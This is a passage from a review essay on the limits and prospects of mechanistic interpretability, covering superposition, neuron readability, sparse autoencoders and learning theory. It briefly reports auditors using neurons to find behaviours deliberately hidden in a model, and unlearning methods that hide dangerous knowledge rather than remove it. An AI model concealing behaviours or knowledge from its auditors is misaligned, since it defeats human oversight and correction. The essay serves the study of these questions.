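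There are also ways around some of the complexity results. Researchers can rewrite the search for a circuit that works on one input as a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a mathematical duality that can often find or approximate the smallest circuit much faster than trying every subset. Researchers may not need the smallest circuit, though. Nanda and colleagues explained most of the addition network by noticing waves in its weights, without proving that their circuit was minimal. The complexity results are therefore a problem for anyone who wants a guaranteed, automatic explanation of every behaviour, but they do little to prevent partial understanding.

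### Concepts that people lack

Researchers might find a short description of a network but be unable to understand it, because it uses concepts that no person has. Batterman and Woodward accept that the features networks use to classify images may not translate into human categories, and they regard this as an empirical question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposing view as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. The principle has some support, because the world has regularities, the training data reflect them, and a network generalises to the extent that it picks them up. But the network may not store them in a form people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. This explains why researchers in the field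 rely on the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. Better evidence comes from particular cases, such as the addition network, but most of these are small.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts the listener already has, and people can learn new ones. For example, multiplication modulo 113 looked disordered until someone listed the numbers by exponent. Boge worries that networks may find patterns scientists cannot describe, but scientists might be able to describe some of them after learning new concepts. Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people the concepts that machines use, though it is unknown whether people could learn all of them.

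### Superposition

Studies of single hidden units, usually called neurons, gave a more specific reason to expect alien concepts. In one image network, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such mixtures was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron values.

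Two neurons can store three features if the features are assigned directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for feature 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature 3. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two neuron values by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the neuron values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear half as strong as they are. The scheme works well as long as few features are present at once. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so an observer can learn little from its value alone.

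Neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons might store two features along the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

If superposition is widespread, researchers have to separate a network's overlapping features before they can interpret it. Many therefore stopped studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders and similar substitutes.

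### How readable are single neurons?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the early examples, argued that the field had misread its evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1, a closely studied image network, had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

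Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though in a different model and with weaker tools. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated functions made more sense once their development was traced. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

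In a companion study of another open model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the same idea. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they were studying at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that says "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fires for Wyoming. In a harder test, simulating neurons from their descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage done by switching them off.

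In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

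Other results are less encouraging. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the new results hold for those companies' unpublished models.

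A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raised a different problem by measuring 23 open models. They asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss could rise by at most 2.9%. These are the results for models in which every neuron is available for every token:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
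| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total (down from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3). Reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take a person 79 hours at one label per second, and the labels would still not explain how the neurons work together.

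The neuron findings therefore answer the worry about alien concepts well, at least for open language models. They are a much weaker answer to Lillicrap and Kording, since a list can be very long even if every item is clear. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to share some of our concepts. A network trained on protein structures or on games of Go against itself might share fewer.

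Readability may vary within one model too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a privileged set of internal representations that a model can put into words and use in flexible reasoning. A much larger volume of automatic processing underlies this set. Researchers who can read the set have learned something real about the model, even if they cannot read the rest.

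### A poor record

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They wrote that years of work had given little insight into how AI systems behave, and that a complex system may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. They preferred to start from broad patterns of activity across a whole model.

Some of the disappointing results came from inside the field. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. This damage is easy to overlook because, by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, training with a tenth of the computing power raises the loss by only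 12%, and training with a hundredth raises it by 26%. By the same rough conversion, the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted corresponds to giving up over 40% of the computing power, so what they switched off was not negligible.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. That December the team set out a "pragmatic vision" in which it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models, choose problems that matter for safety, and measure progress on concrete tasks. Gao defended the ambitious aim the same month, arguing that understanding how a model works makes it easier to find out why it misbehaves. He also pointed to progress with models trained to have mostly zero weights, whose circuits are easier to isolate. Earlier in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's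 chief executive, had written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

The field is still divided between the two camps that Simon and colleagues describe, an ambitious one that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic one that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The most encouraging work for the ambitious camp in late 2026 is on neurons, and these neurons have also been tested on practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text, where they generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find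 behaviours that had been deliberately hidden in a model.

They also revealed a problem that wasn't visible from a test score. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it answers fewer questions on the subject correctly. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tried seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who needs to know whether the knowledge could come back has a reason to look inside the model, even if a trained classifier is better at spotting harmful text.

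The poor record, unlike the arguments about length and complexity, also counts against partial understanding, because the tools did worse than simpler ones at limited, practical jobs. New results could overturn this argument more easily than the others. If Cammarata is right, part of the record reflects a mistaken decision to stop studying neurons and is weak evidence about networks themselves. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that success stories were multiplying fast while outsiders' responses ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Such doubts could be reasonable despite the successes in a field that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many striking results but little agreement on how they fit together.

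### Decades of theory

The search for a mathematical theory of neural networks has an even longer record of disappointment. It has gone on for decades, so a sceptic can say that somebody would have found a theory by now if one existed. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have much more to study. Successful deep networks are fairly recent, and some of the regularities a theory should explain, such as similar representations in different models, appeared only as models grew over the last few years. Researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and more of them are doing so, including physicists and neuroscientists. Major sciences have also usually taken at least several decades to develop.

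This explains why past failure is weak evidence, but gives only a modest reason to expect success. The test will be whether the field solves the ten problems within a decade, as Simon and colleagues expect.

Another complaint is that current theory covers only simple systems, such as linear networks, which are very far from large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time. In the meantime, they hope for theories of small pieces, which can be useful without a theory of the whole. The rules for scaling learning rates are one example. They also argue that science often advances by identifying the right basic objects. Chemists benefit from knowing that matter is made of atoms, even though they will never calculate the motion of every atom in a flask.

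The comparison with atoms is slightly overstated, because language models are not made of deep linear networks the way water is made of atoms. A linear network is a simplification, and a result about it carries over to language models only if the simplification preserved whatever produced that result. The conserved quantities of linear networks do carry over to some nonlinear networks, but other results may not.

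Some people think that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues want both. They observe that it is very hard to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by the brightness of pixels, and that people invented deep learning for this reason. This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording say about the world, but it does not refute learning mechanics, which does not try to write such functions down. The complaint about primitive objects is a reason to doubt that a full theory of large models will come soon, but it does not count against theories of their parts.

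### Leaving the work to AI

Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that future AI systems might understand a network that no person could. If so, there may be little point in people trying. Simon and colleagues give three replies. First, theory is already useful, so it is worth doing before any such AI arrives. Second, breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. Third, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to oversee themselves, so they need a theory that people can understand.

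The reply about scientists working with AI is a forecast, but AI already does a large share of the work. Tigges and colleagues' agents ran the experiments on neurons and wrote the descriptions. AI did even more in Elie's *J-space, open models*. Elie had some questions about the work of Gurnee and colleagues, asked Anthropic's model Fable to suggest more, and then let it run experiments on open models almost autonomously. Fable also wrote most of the article. Elie would never have had time to do this alone, but admits to not being an expert and says the design of the experiments might not make sense to one. AI greatly reduced the time Elie needed for the research, but didn't give Elie the knowledge needed to judge it.

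Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Suppose an AI system produced a correct explanation of a large network that no person could follow. On this view, the explanation would not give people an understanding of the network. If the AI counts as grasping the explanation, then it would understand the network, and people might have good reason to believe that it does.

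They could get such a reason by testing the AI's forecasts, for example of what will happen when they change certain parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network used only for its outputs to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as its past success. An AI whose explanations nobody can follow would be an oracle about other networks. Relying on it could be sensible, but people would again be judging it by its record, which would leave the same doubts about rare errors and unfamiliar conditions.

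Most cases will probably be less extreme. No physicist understands all of physics, but physicists collectively understand a great deal, because each part has someone who understands it and can explain it. An AI's account of a network could work similarly if people can look up and check the part they need. Someone investigating a dangerous answer might read the descriptions of the few dozen neurons that mattered most to it, switch some of them off, and see whether the answer changes. That person would understand something about the network, even if an AI had written every description and nobody ever read the rest.
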